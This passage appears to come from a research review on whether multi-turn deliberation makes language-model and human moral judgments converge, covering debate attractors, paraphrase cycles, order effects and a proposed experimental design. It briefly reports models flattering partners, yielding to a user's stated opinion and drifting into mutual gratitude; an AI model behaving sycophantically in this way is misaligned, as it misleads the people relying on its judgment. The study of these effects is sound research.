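With 20 topics, chance alone would produce a squared distance of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 between two centres. The actual squared distances are at least about five times as large, so the models have different typical endpoints. The separation is modest, though, since for six of the eight models the squared distance between the centres is smaller than the model's own spread.

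The last column shows that the spread between models can grow while the spread within a model shrinks. The final messages of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen were more alike across topics than their first messages, even as the models became less like one another. A researcher who pooled these models would find that conversation increases the spread of endpoints, while one who studied only Gemini Flash would find that it reduces the spread.

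The column should be read with some caution. Six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, probably because that turn is the opening statement they all received. The direction of change also depends on the measure, since spread grew in every model when Ko and Geiping reduced the 384 numbers to two. Scatter across topics also differs from D(T), the spread among runs on one question. A model that ended every debate by thanking its partner would have little scatter across topics, whatever it had concluded about each one.

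### How one model pulls another

When two different models debated, their final messages were usually closer together than their self-play endpoints. The distance shrank by 23.6% on average across 17 pairings. It shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew by 1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and m is model A's endpoint after debating B, then

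$$\text{pull on A}=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

The pull is 0 if A makes no progress toward B's usual endpoint and 1 if A reaches it. It averaged 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, which Ko and Geiping call malleable, and 0.266 for Claude Haiku, which they call resistant.

These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. Suppose two models have the same typical endpoint and their runs vary around it equally by chance. A fresh run of model A without a partner would then seem to have moved halfway toward B's endpoint on average, because A's original endpoint was partly due to chance. A pull of 0.5 can therefore appear without any influence, and models whose runs vary a lot will seem more malleable than they are.

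The shrinking distance doesn't have this flaw, but it has another possible explanation. Two messages from one conversation share details that messages from separate conversations don't, which may make them similar even if neither model has adopted the other's habits.

The clearest evidence that the models influence each other is in their behaviour. Another language model scored every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and *meta-commentary* (remarks about the conversation itself). Claude Haiku made more of these remarks than any other model, and its partners made more of them with Haiku than with copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and a smaller version of Gemini Flash increased their partners' flattery most.

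### Agents with a fixed belief of their own

An attractor may belong to each participant and not to the conversation. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, model a group in which every agent has a fixed belief, its *anchor*, that keeps drawing it back. In their experiments three agents sat in a ring, and each saw only the previous agent's answer. If $x_i(k)$ is agent i's opinion in round k and $b_i$ its anchor, the rule is

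$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+c\,\bigl[x_{i-1}(k)-x_i(k)\bigr]+\beta_i\,\bigl[b_i-x_i(k)\bigr].$$

The first bracket moves the agent toward its neighbour and the second toward its anchor. The process settles when the two pulls cancel out. For example, if c and β are both 0.3 and the anchors are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the agents end at about 0.69, 0.64 and 0.47 wherever they begin, so they never fully agree.

Two older rules are special cases. Without anchors, agents only average their opinions with their neighbours', and the group in the ring ends at the average of its starting opinions. If each agent's anchor is its own first opinion, that opinion keeps influencing it in every round. Under both of these rules, raising every agent's starting opinion by 0.2 raises every final opinion by 0.2. With fixed anchors and a β of 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, the same difference shrinks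 by a third each round and is 0.025 after five. A group can settle under all three rules, but its endpoint is independent of its starting opinions only with fixed anchors.

Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rules to 90 five-round deliberations about medical diagnosis, 30 for each of three models. In many runs with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose well above every agent's first estimate. Averaging can't produce such a rise, but an anchor outside the range of the first estimates can. The final opinions lay within the range of the estimated anchors in 74% of runs for Llama, 74% for Qwen3-32B and 60% for gpt-oss-20b.

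That agreement is partly built in, because Pokharel and Dantu estimated each run's anchors from the run itself. A better test is whether anchors estimated from some runs predict another run on the same case. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, the anchor rule scored 0.44 for Llama, against about 0.05 for the older rules. For Qwen it did about as well as the older rules, and for gpt-oss it did far worse, at −0.94. So only the Llama results are reasonable evidence of a fixed belief that draws separate runs to the same place. Pokharel and Dantu add that they inferred the anchor from the models' answers and haven't found it inside any model.

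### Loops that cycle, narrow or wander

Repeated rewriting is simpler than debate and settles more visibly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous version. The wording settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. In one example, the description of the US Senate's filibuster alternated between "safeguard" and "protection".

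For versions $w_1$ to $w_M$, they measured the cycle by

$$\tau=1-\frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=3}^{M}d(w_i,w_{i-2}),$$

where d is the share of the text that one would have to edit to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle gives 1, but so does a text that never changes, so one also has to compare neighbouring versions. On English sentences, τ was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, where the cycle was weaker. The cycles survived higher temperatures, random switching among four prompts and alternation among four models. When each new version had to differ from the previous two, a three-step cycle appeared.

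Cycles can make measurements of endpoint spread misleading. Two runs that follow the same cycle one step apart will have different endpoints at every length, even though they share an attractor. Comparing each run's endpoint with the other run's last two states would reveal the shared cycle.

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own text in a loop, the instruction can determine whether the text settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops on an 8-billion-parameter model, both starting from the same sentence about the power of music. One prompt asked the model to make the sentence more fluent without changing its meaning. Successive versions stayed very similar, and the text settled into a narrow region after about 20 steps. The other prompt asked the model to summarize the text and negate its main idea. Successive versions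 differed greatly, and no stable region appeared.

Tacheny calls these loops *contractive* and *exploratory*. But each prompt was run only once, so "contractive" means only that a run stopped moving much. Several such runs could each settle in a different place, leaving a large endpoint spread. The loops also behaved much as their prompts instructed. The contrast still matters for moral reflection, because "refine your view" and "find the strongest case against your view" are both reasonable instructions, and endpoint spread might change differently with the length of deliberation under each.

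A loop that looks settled may also be temporary. Farid studied repetition loops, in which a model keeps producing the same words, in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small, older models. The longer a loop lasts, the harder it is to leave, but only up to a point. A temperature too low to break a loop in a short text may therefore be high enough to break it in a longer one.

### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that models stray further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. At every turn, they compared a model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. In simulated customer-service conversations, the gap stayed within a fairly narrow range. Reminding the models of the goal lowered the average gap by 6% to 12%.

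In a separate eight-turn writing task, they estimated the level at which the gap, y, settles by fitting

$$y(t+1)-y(t)=a+b\,y(t)+\text{noise}.$$

The expected change is zero at y = −a/b, which is 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B without reminders. Dongre and colleagues take a negative slope b as evidence of a force restoring the gap to this level. But a gap equal to 15 plus independent noise at each turn would also give a negative slope, of exactly −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05, so they don't suggest a gradual return.

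For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44. If this estimate were accurate, any departure from the level would change sign and grow by 44% each turn, so the conversations would not settle. But eight turns are probably too few for a reliable fit.

The gap between a run and the reference model may well still level off, but its size doesn't determine how far apart different runs end up. Neither does a run's distance from its own starting point. The reference model also responds to the conversation as it develops, so the gap need not grow if the conversation leads both models to respond strangely.

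### Closeness in text and closeness in view

Most of this evidence comes from comparing texts, but similar texts can express conflicting opinions. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed by two words had embeddings with a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that when searching for arguments, the hardest texts to tell apart are those for and against the same claim, because they share so much of its wording.

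Ko and Geiping also asked each model for its opinion after every turn of their debates, which allows a direct check of whether similar embeddings mean agreement. The questionnaire had six statements, three on each side of the proposal, rated from 1 to 5. For the Gemini and GPT models, similar embeddings came with softer opinions or more talk of consensus. For Grok, the supporter's and the opponent's messages became similar while their stated opinions stayed apart, so anyone looking only at the embeddings would have wrongly concluded that the two sides were coming to agree.

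Even the stated opinions are hard to interpret. Each debater was told that it "intrinsically" believed its side's view, so Grok may have held steady because it was following its role, and other models may have softened because they failed to keep to theirs. The neutral discussions avoid this problem, and in them each model's average support settled at its own level, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. But that average combines views on the death penalty with views on electric vehicles, so it can hide large changes on particular questions.

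*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) measures views more directly. Two copies of a model with opposed personas argue for ten rounds about a choice between two options, and each ends every message with its decision. The researchers remove the decisions before passing the messages on, so that only the arguments can influence the other side. They also keep only conversations that begin in disagreement. This suits a study of how agreement arises, but it would bias a measure of spread, because opposed pairs can only stay opposed or come together, and pairs that start in agreement and then split are left out.

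The choice of starting point can also hide movement. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied simulated people assigned values from an international survey. It reports that only 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted by its strict measure, which compares their first two conversations with their whole history. Yet the distribution of values in the simulated populations became distorted, and many moderate characters ended up with more traditional values. The drift measure would miss a shift that happens as soon as a model starts talking. Researchers who want to know how strongly an attractor pulls should therefore measure from the assigned view as well as from the first answer.

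### What settling is evidence of

A conversation might settle because the participants have found the best arguments, or because they have stopped looking for objections. If nobody is challenging a view, it will remain stable whether or not it is right. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. Messages also shifted from appeals to logic and evidence toward appeals to feeling. That doesn't prove that the late arguments were worse, since the score measures how a message is framed, not whether its reasoning is sound.

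Some endpoints contain hardly any argument. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model ended up exchanging thanks and compliments. Ko and Geiping also recount a 2025 finding by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. This pattern is known as the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

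Some newer models also show the pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached this state in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The topic did not vary between models, so these differences fit an explanation based on training better than one based on topic.

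Medical diagnosis has correct answers, so it can show how often a group is wrong when it finishes deliberating. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, the final average opinion favoured the wrong disease in 17 of 30 runs with Llama and 13 of 30 with each of the other models. As they point out, an anchor pulls an agent toward its prior belief whether or not that belief is correct. Llama had the strongest evidence of an anchor and was also the least accurate, although the difference of four runs could be due to chance.

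Stability still has some value, because there would be little reason to act on a moral view that changed with every further hour of reflection. But two models can settle firmly on opposite answers, and then stability can't show which is right. Agreement between runs of one model adds little, because the runs share whatever bias produced the answer. Agreement would mean more if the participants had different training and had kept raising serious objections.

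One of Ko and Geiping's debates shows how hard it may be to sustain objections. Claude Haiku and a Gemini model had reached a consensus about banning phones in schools, and Haiku asked whether they had "actually stress-tested" it or were merely reinforcing it. The Gemini model agreed, calling this "a critical metacognitive insight".

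## Does more deliberation bring moral judgments together?

Two models can agree at the end of every debate and still reach a different verdict each time. Experiments on moral questions have found plenty of agreement within debates but little sign that extra deliberation makes verdicts depend less on accidents, such as who speaks first or which case comes up first. Telling people to reflect changed their average judgment but had no detectable effect on how much their judgments depended on order. Most of these experiments compare only two amounts of deliberation, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the relationship between the length of deliberation and the spread of verdicts.

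### Agreement within a debate

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave pairs of language models 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts that had most divided the forum's readers. In one format, both models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's reply and answered again, for up to four rounds.

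| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed by round 4 | Dilemmas in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 90.6% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 87.1% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 82.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Each debate ended as soon as the models agreed, so they had no opportunity to move apart again. That could explain why disagreement seems to fall steeply with the number of rounds. Two models that picked their verdicts afresh in every round, with a 53% chance of agreeing each time, would reach agreement within four rounds on 95% of dilemmas without becoming any more alike.

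Chance can't explain everything here, though. GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, so nearly all of the 290 agreements they reached after the first round must have come from Gemini adopting GPT's verdict. In about 120 other debates, Gemini changed its verdict but the two still didn't agree. The models' reasons also became more similar. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, and by 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed.

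When the models spoke in turn, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round if Claude went first and GPT second, but only about 40% did if GPT went first. When neither model could see the other's verdict, 66% ended in the first round. Reading GPT's answer may have prompted Claude to look for objections, although the instructions also differed between the two formats.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate stubbornness from conformity. GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and 8.7 times as high if another model had just given it in the same round. Both figures were the highest of the three models, so GPT was the most stubborn in one debate format and the most compliant in the other. Another model's verdict in the same round hardly changed Claude's odds of choosing it.

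When all three models took turns, the models in each group agreed on virtually every dilemma, but groups that differed only in speaking order reached different verdicts on some of them. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the verdicts cleared the person who had posted the dilemma, an effect that disappeared when Claude spoke second. D(T) concerns this difference between groups, which the study shows only at the end of the debate. Each debate ran once, so the difference can't be compared with the variation between identical runs, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that verdicts on individual dilemmas might change on another run.

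The instructions also affect how readily models change their verdicts. When the prompt emphasized consensus more, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini. But its agreement with Claude rose only from 91% to 94%. Because both models answered at once, they sometimes swapped verdicts and still disagreed.

### The same arguments in one message or two

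The order of the arguments can matter as much as the order of the speakers. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about situations an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one consideration for an action and one against it. A simulated user presented both in a single message or in two successive messages, in either order. With further variations, this produced 48,000 conversations across the four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated the advice in every answer, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

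All four models gave more weight to the later consideration when the two came in separate messages, but order made no significant difference to the average rating when both came in one message. Across all conversations, reversing the order reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and changing from one message to two reversed it in 10% to 24%.

This gives two points on the curve, and the effect of order is larger in the longer conversation. But the longer conversation differs in more than length, since the model has to answer once with only one side presented. Tennant and colleagues mention that the model may also treat the user's second message as a hint about what the user wants to do. The main figures pool conversations of two to five turns, so they can't show whether the effect of order fades as a conversation continues.

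Some of the reversals may be noise. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used one random seed per model, but they did not rerun identical prompts, which commercial models can still answer differently. Noise should favour the earlier consideration as often as the later one, so the direction of the reversals can partly separate noise from the effect of order. If, for example, 16% of cases reversed toward the later consideration and 6% toward the earlier one, noise could account for about 12 of the 22 percentage points, and order would have to account for the other 10.

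No model met all of the study's criteria for robustness. A remark about the weather barely affected any of the four, moving the average rating by less than 0.03. When the user began by stating an opinion, the GPT and Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, while Claude showed no significant change. These average shifts are small by the standard Tennant and colleagues used for the weather remark, where they treated any difference below 0.20 as negligible. On individual dilemmas, however, the user's opinion sometimes moved the rating by as much as 1.5.

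### Does reflection protect people from order effects?

The closest thing to a perturbation experiment with two amounts of human reflection is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in random order. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other was either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

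Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median response time for the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They were also more likely to give Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came second (45%) than when it came first (24%). Reflection did not detectably reduce these differences in either group.

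Reflection also did not detectably reduce the effect of wording in two other problems, about a disease and a nuclear accident. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit of reflection. A rough calculation from the sample size gives a 95% chance of detecting a benefit if reflection reduced the effect of case order on the share of equal ratings from 32 percentage points to 13. If reflection reduced the effect only from 26 points to 19, the chance would be less than one in four. The extra reflection also lasted less than a minute per case.

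Years of study didn't seem to help either. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. These professors had done most of their reflecting before the experiment, so their results suggest that a new influence such as the order of the cases can still change a long-considered view. They don't show whether a chance influence early in those years would have had a lasting effect.

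### Changing the average without reducing the spread

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, reflection changed people's judgments but hardly changed how much they disagreed. The share who gave both cases the same rating was 54% without the instructions to reflect and 39% with them. The chance that two randomly chosen participants would disagree about whether the cases deserved the same rating was 50% in the first group (2 × 0.54 × 0.46) and 48% in the second.

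The order of the cases also contributes little to the total spread of answers. Two people who each judged Push and Switch would disagree about equivalence 43% of the time on average if they saw the cases in the same order, and 47% if they saw them in opposite orders. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between people, which wouldn't arise if one could rerun the same person's reflection.

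Group averages also can't show how many people the order affects. The rise from 24% to 45% could occur if 21% of people would change their answer with the order, all in the same direction, or if 69% would, with many changes in opposite directions cancelling out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups is not enough to estimate the extent of such effects, so they tested four kinds of framing on the same people.

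Later work has broadened the evidence on philosophers without testing reflection again. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a large preregistered experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople judged five scenarios, each with a different framing effect. Taken together, the framings affected both groups, and the effect was not significantly smaller in philosophers. When the scenarios were analysed separately, philosophers showed a clear effect only in the one based on the disease problem. Laypeople also responded to whether a question mentioned the swimmers an action would save or the fisherman it would kill. Everyone answered under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show whether longer deliberation changes these judgments.

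### How much do judgments change anyway?

An order effect is easier to interpret when compared with how much people's judgments vary without it. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, the retest study of six sacrificial dilemmas, included a third session about a week after the second.

| | Sessions 1 and 2 | Sessions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 288 | 241 |
| Average correlation between ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
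| Ratings that changed | 49% | 43% |
| Average size of a change, in scale points | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |

Ratings moved by an average of 0.95 points over the first week and 0.77 over the second, calculated by multiplying the share of ratings that changed by the size of the change. The effect of order on Switch was 1.0 point, about as large as the ordinary change in a judgment over a week, while the effects on Drop and Push were smaller, at 0.5 and 0.3 points. The comparison is rough because participants in one study rated how good or bad an act was, and those in the other judged whether someone should do it. The order effects are also shifts in an average, in which opposite changes cancel out.

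Judgments were slightly more stable in the second week. People may have settled on a view, or remembered their previous answers better after seeing the dilemmas twice. Some participants also dropped out, and the less consistent ones may have been more likely to leave.

Reasons seem to explain few of the changes. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that 46.5% of participants had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, but only 16.2% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those people accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two sessions. The odds that a participant would change a rating between the second and third sessions were about three times as high if they had changed it the week before. The paper presents this as evidence against reasoned changes, which should last. The pattern fits people who find a case evenly balanced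 and answer differently each time, although someone still working through a dilemma might also change twice.

Comparing the first session with the third would help separate this kind of noise from gradual drift. If each answer reports a fixed view with fresh noise, answers two weeks apart should correlate about as strongly as answers one week apart. If views drift at random from their latest position, the two-week correlation should fall to about 0.49, the product of the two weekly correlations.

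Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability for sacrificial dilemmas and for two general questionnaires about morality. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a longer series of sessions on choices between kidney patients, in which 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 of them completed all five. But the sessions repeat the questions without requiring any deliberation in between, so such data can show how the noise floor changes over days or weeks but not how a given amount of reflection affects it.

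### A score that levels off

Research on *moral self-correction* in language models, where a model produces less harmful output when a prompt tells it to, provides measurements over many rounds. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found this ability in models with at least 22 billion parameters that had been trained with human feedback.

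In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave models the same very general instruction in every round, for example to avoid bias and stereotypes, without saying what was wrong with the previous answer. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. When the models had to make text less toxic, the improvement levelled off after about six rounds.

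Runs can have stable scores without reaching the same endpoint. Suppose every run answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in every round. Two runs might miss the same 20 questions and agree on everything, or they might miss entirely different questions and disagree on 40. Similarly, two sentences can be equally free of toxic language but recommend opposite things.

Liu and colleagues also tracked the model's uncertainty, which fell for about ten rounds. For written answers, they measured how much the likely answers differed in meaning. This is closer to spread, but it covers only the possible next answers in a single conversation, given what came before. If half of the runs became certain that an act was wrong and the other half that it was right, uncertainty would fall to zero in every run while D(T) rose. The study therefore shows how confidence within runs changed over rounds, but not how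 the distance between runs changed.

They propose that the instruction activates a moral concept in the model's hidden states, that this concept makes the model more certain, and that greater certainty makes its outputs vary less. To test the first step, they trained a classifier to recognize toxic text and measured how closely the hidden states matched its "non-toxic" direction. The match levelled off under repeated moral instructions. Immoral instructions also produced a stable state, but a more toxic one.

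In the second step, the change in the concept between two rounds correctly predicted whether uncertainty would rise or fall 83% of the time. This supports a connection but doesn't establish that the concept causes the change in uncertainty. If uncertainty falls between most pairs of rounds, always predicting a fall would also be right most of the time.

In another test, Liu and colleagues inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of a conversation that otherwise contained moral ones. The hidden states immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The model seems to stay in its settled state because the moral instruction is repeated each round, much as the policy committees reread their scenario in every round. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) also concludes that models are not morally sensitive and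 make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves. Either way, the levelling off is weak evidence that open-ended reflection would settle, because the instruction already specifies which way to move.

### Groups that shift together

Discussion can also move a group's average view. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit a larger number of people. Working alone, each model first rated the harmful act from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, having been told to work toward a shared judgment, and reflected on it privately at the end.

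Groups found the harmful act more acceptable than single models did in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, but not in dilemmas with indirect harm. In the personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. The effect varied a good deal between models. It was largest for Gemma 3, and for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

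This is a shift in the mean between two conditions, and the spread may not have changed, because runs that all move the same way can stay as far apart as before. Keshmirian and colleagues analyzed the average, but they repeated each trial three times, so their data could give a rough estimate of the spread in each condition. The conditions also differ both in the length of deliberation and in whether the model deliberates alone or with others. Having a single model reconsider its answer six times would show how much of the shift depends on discussion.

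Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a recent study that traced this change to greater sensitivity to consequences. Solitary reflection seems to work differently. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. People who thought about reasons for their answers were more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against lying, than people who relied on intuition. Sensitivity to consequences increased in only one of the three experiments. Greater sensitivity to norms may be why reflection made participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment judge Push and Drop more harshly.

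If both findings hold, the judgments of people who deliberate in groups could diverge from those of people who deliberate alone on the same dilemma, even if each method brought its own users' judgments closer together. How people deliberate may also matter more than how long they spend. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, time spent did not consistently account for the effect, and participants who thought carefully about their intuitions showed no similar increase in sensitivity to norms.

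## What experiment could tell the explanations apart?

An experiment that separates the influence of the starting point from that of chance has to vary the wording, repeat each wording, and do both at several lengths of deliberation. Existing studies leave out at least one of these. For example, Shimao and colleagues repeated noisy runs only with unchanged wording, and Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model because of the cost.

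The design below is a proposal. It combines methods from the earlier sections with recent work on testing language models.

### The design

In the simplest version, one language model reflects alone on one question, such as which of the three policies should decide who gets the kidney.

1. Prepare three sets of 20 starts. In the first set, all 20 are the original wording, which is a perturbation of size zero. In the second, each start changes a few words. In the third, each start changes most of the words but keeps every fact.
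2. In each round, have the model raise the strongest objection to its current view, answer it and restate the view. Show the reworded question only in round 1 and the original afterwards, so that the difference acts only at the start.
3. Run every start 10 times with different random seeds, in random order.
4. Record the model's position after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds.
5. Repeat the experiment without noise if the model allows it.

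The 20 starts in the first set are identical, so any difference between their results beyond chance means there is a fault in the experiment. For example, the provider may have updated the model between batches of runs.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for grading the perturbations. The researchers reworded the morally important phrases in 50 medical dilemmas, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and gave each version to three models ten times. The models departed from their usual recommendation in about 3% of identical reruns and in fewer than 9% of runs at every degree of rewording. The number of changed words made almost no difference, so it may be a poor measure of a perturbation's size. Recommendations changed far more often when the researchers reversed the values, for example by having the patient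 prefer the other treatment. A study of reflection needs a similar control, because a measure that never changes would make any process look stable.

How the researcher asks for the position also matters. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas in many logically equivalent forms. On a scale from −1 to 1, the choice between "approve" and "oppose" shifted one model's apparent position by 0.91, while ratings typically varied by about 0.14 between equivalent forms. The researcher should therefore ask for ratings of each policy in several forms and average them. The variation between forms would also show how much of the spread comes from the questions rather than the deliberation.

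### Stop the runs or question them along the way?

Asking for a view partway through can change the rest of the run. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" into the conversation as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. Across 22 models, the inserted answer shifted later answers toward it or away from it, depending on the questions, the model's training and the prompt.

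Asking could also make runs look more settled. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared a message that made agents commit to a strategy with a filler message of the same length. It reports less variable behaviour after the commitment message, although the difference from agents that received no message was not statistically significant.

The remedy described earlier is to question a copy of the conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses this method to track whether one model is persuading another. The copy has to keep the conversation's turn-by-turn format, because pasting a transcript into a fresh prompt may change the answer. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), some small models gave visibly different estimates of a coin's bias when all the flips came in one prompt instead of turn by turn.

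Copying a run partway through can change the text it goes on to produce, even if the copy is exact and the run is supposed to be deterministic. Servers save time by reusing stored calculations for text they have already processed, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this reuse can change a model's output at temperature 0. Researchers should check that a run produces identical text whether or not they have copied it.

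Another option is to have a second model read each turn and label the position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) did this for five-turn conversations in which a simulated user pressed a view, and only 31.5% of the conversations kept the same label from the first turn to the last. This method doesn't interfere with the run, but the labels contain errors, and the first model may have no clear position while it is answering an objection.

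None of these methods shows what the model would have concluded if it had known it had only 4 rounds. To find out, the researcher has to run some separate deliberations in which the model is told how many rounds it has. Doing this at 4 and 16 rounds for one set of starts would be enough to check whether the two kinds of curve agree.

### Splitting the spread into two parts

Suppose there are S starts with R repeats each. Let $y_{ir}(T)$ be the endpoint of repeat r from start i, $\bar y_i(T)$ the average endpoint for start i, and $\bar y(T)$ the average of all endpoints. The variance within starts, W, and the variance between starts, B, are

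$$W(T)=\frac{1}{S(R-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}\lVert y_{ir}(T)-\bar y_i(T)\rVert^2,$$

$$B(T)=\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{i}\lVert \bar y_i(T)-\bar y(T)\rVert^2-\frac{W(T)}{R}.$$

The subtraction in the second formula is necessary because the averages of ten noisy runs differ somewhat even if the wording has no effect. On average, the squared distance between two runs is 2W if they share a start and 2(B + W) if they don't.

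An invented example shows why the split matters. Deliberation runs three times from each of four starting points, and the endpoint is the final weight given to drawing lots.

| Start | Endpoints, experiment 1 | Endpoints, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |
| D | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 |

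The two experiments contain the same twelve numbers, so they have the same D(T). In experiment 1, W is 0.010 and B is 0.083, so the wording accounts for 89% of the variance. In experiment 2, W is 0.107 and the estimate of B is −0.035. A true variance can't be negative, so the best reading is that the wording had no detectable effect.

Several studies of language models have split variance in a similar way:

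- Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. They use the same formulas for pass-or-fail results, with problems in place of starts. For the median model, differences between problems made up about 74% of the variance.
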